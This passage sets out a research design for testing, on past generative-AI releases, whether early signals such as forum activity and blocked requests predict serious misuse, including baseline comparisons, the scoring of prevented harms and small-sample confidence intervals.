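Researchers could test such rules on past releases. They would list every notable release of a new generative capability since 2019, including the ones that led to nothing memorable, which are missing from the stories about pornographers. A separate team, without seeing the signals, would judge which releases led to serious misuse within two years, using a definition written beforehand.

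The first team would then reconstruct what each signal showed at the time. Dated records exist for Civitai and several cybercrime forums, but developers would have to supply the blocked requests and account data. The team should use only information available on each date, since data added years later would make the signals look faster than they were. It could choose thresholds using releases up to 2023 and test them on later ones, recording the hits, false alarms and lead time for each.

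The signals should also have to predict harm better than a simpler method, such as showing a few people a description of each tool and asking what someone without scruples would do with it. Anyone shown a face-swapping program in 2017 might well have said pornography. An adoption curve is worth collecting only if it improves on that guess, either by being right more often or by showing how large a problem will get.

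A successful warning could be scored as a false alarm. If a company saw misuse rising and prevented harm by restricting its tool, the release would look harmless. The researchers would need to record how each company responded and separately analyse the releases where companies intervened.

The number of cases would also be small. If 10 of 100 past releases led to serious misuse and a signal caught 8 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 44% to 97%. At the low end, the signal would miss more than half of the releases that led to serious misuse.
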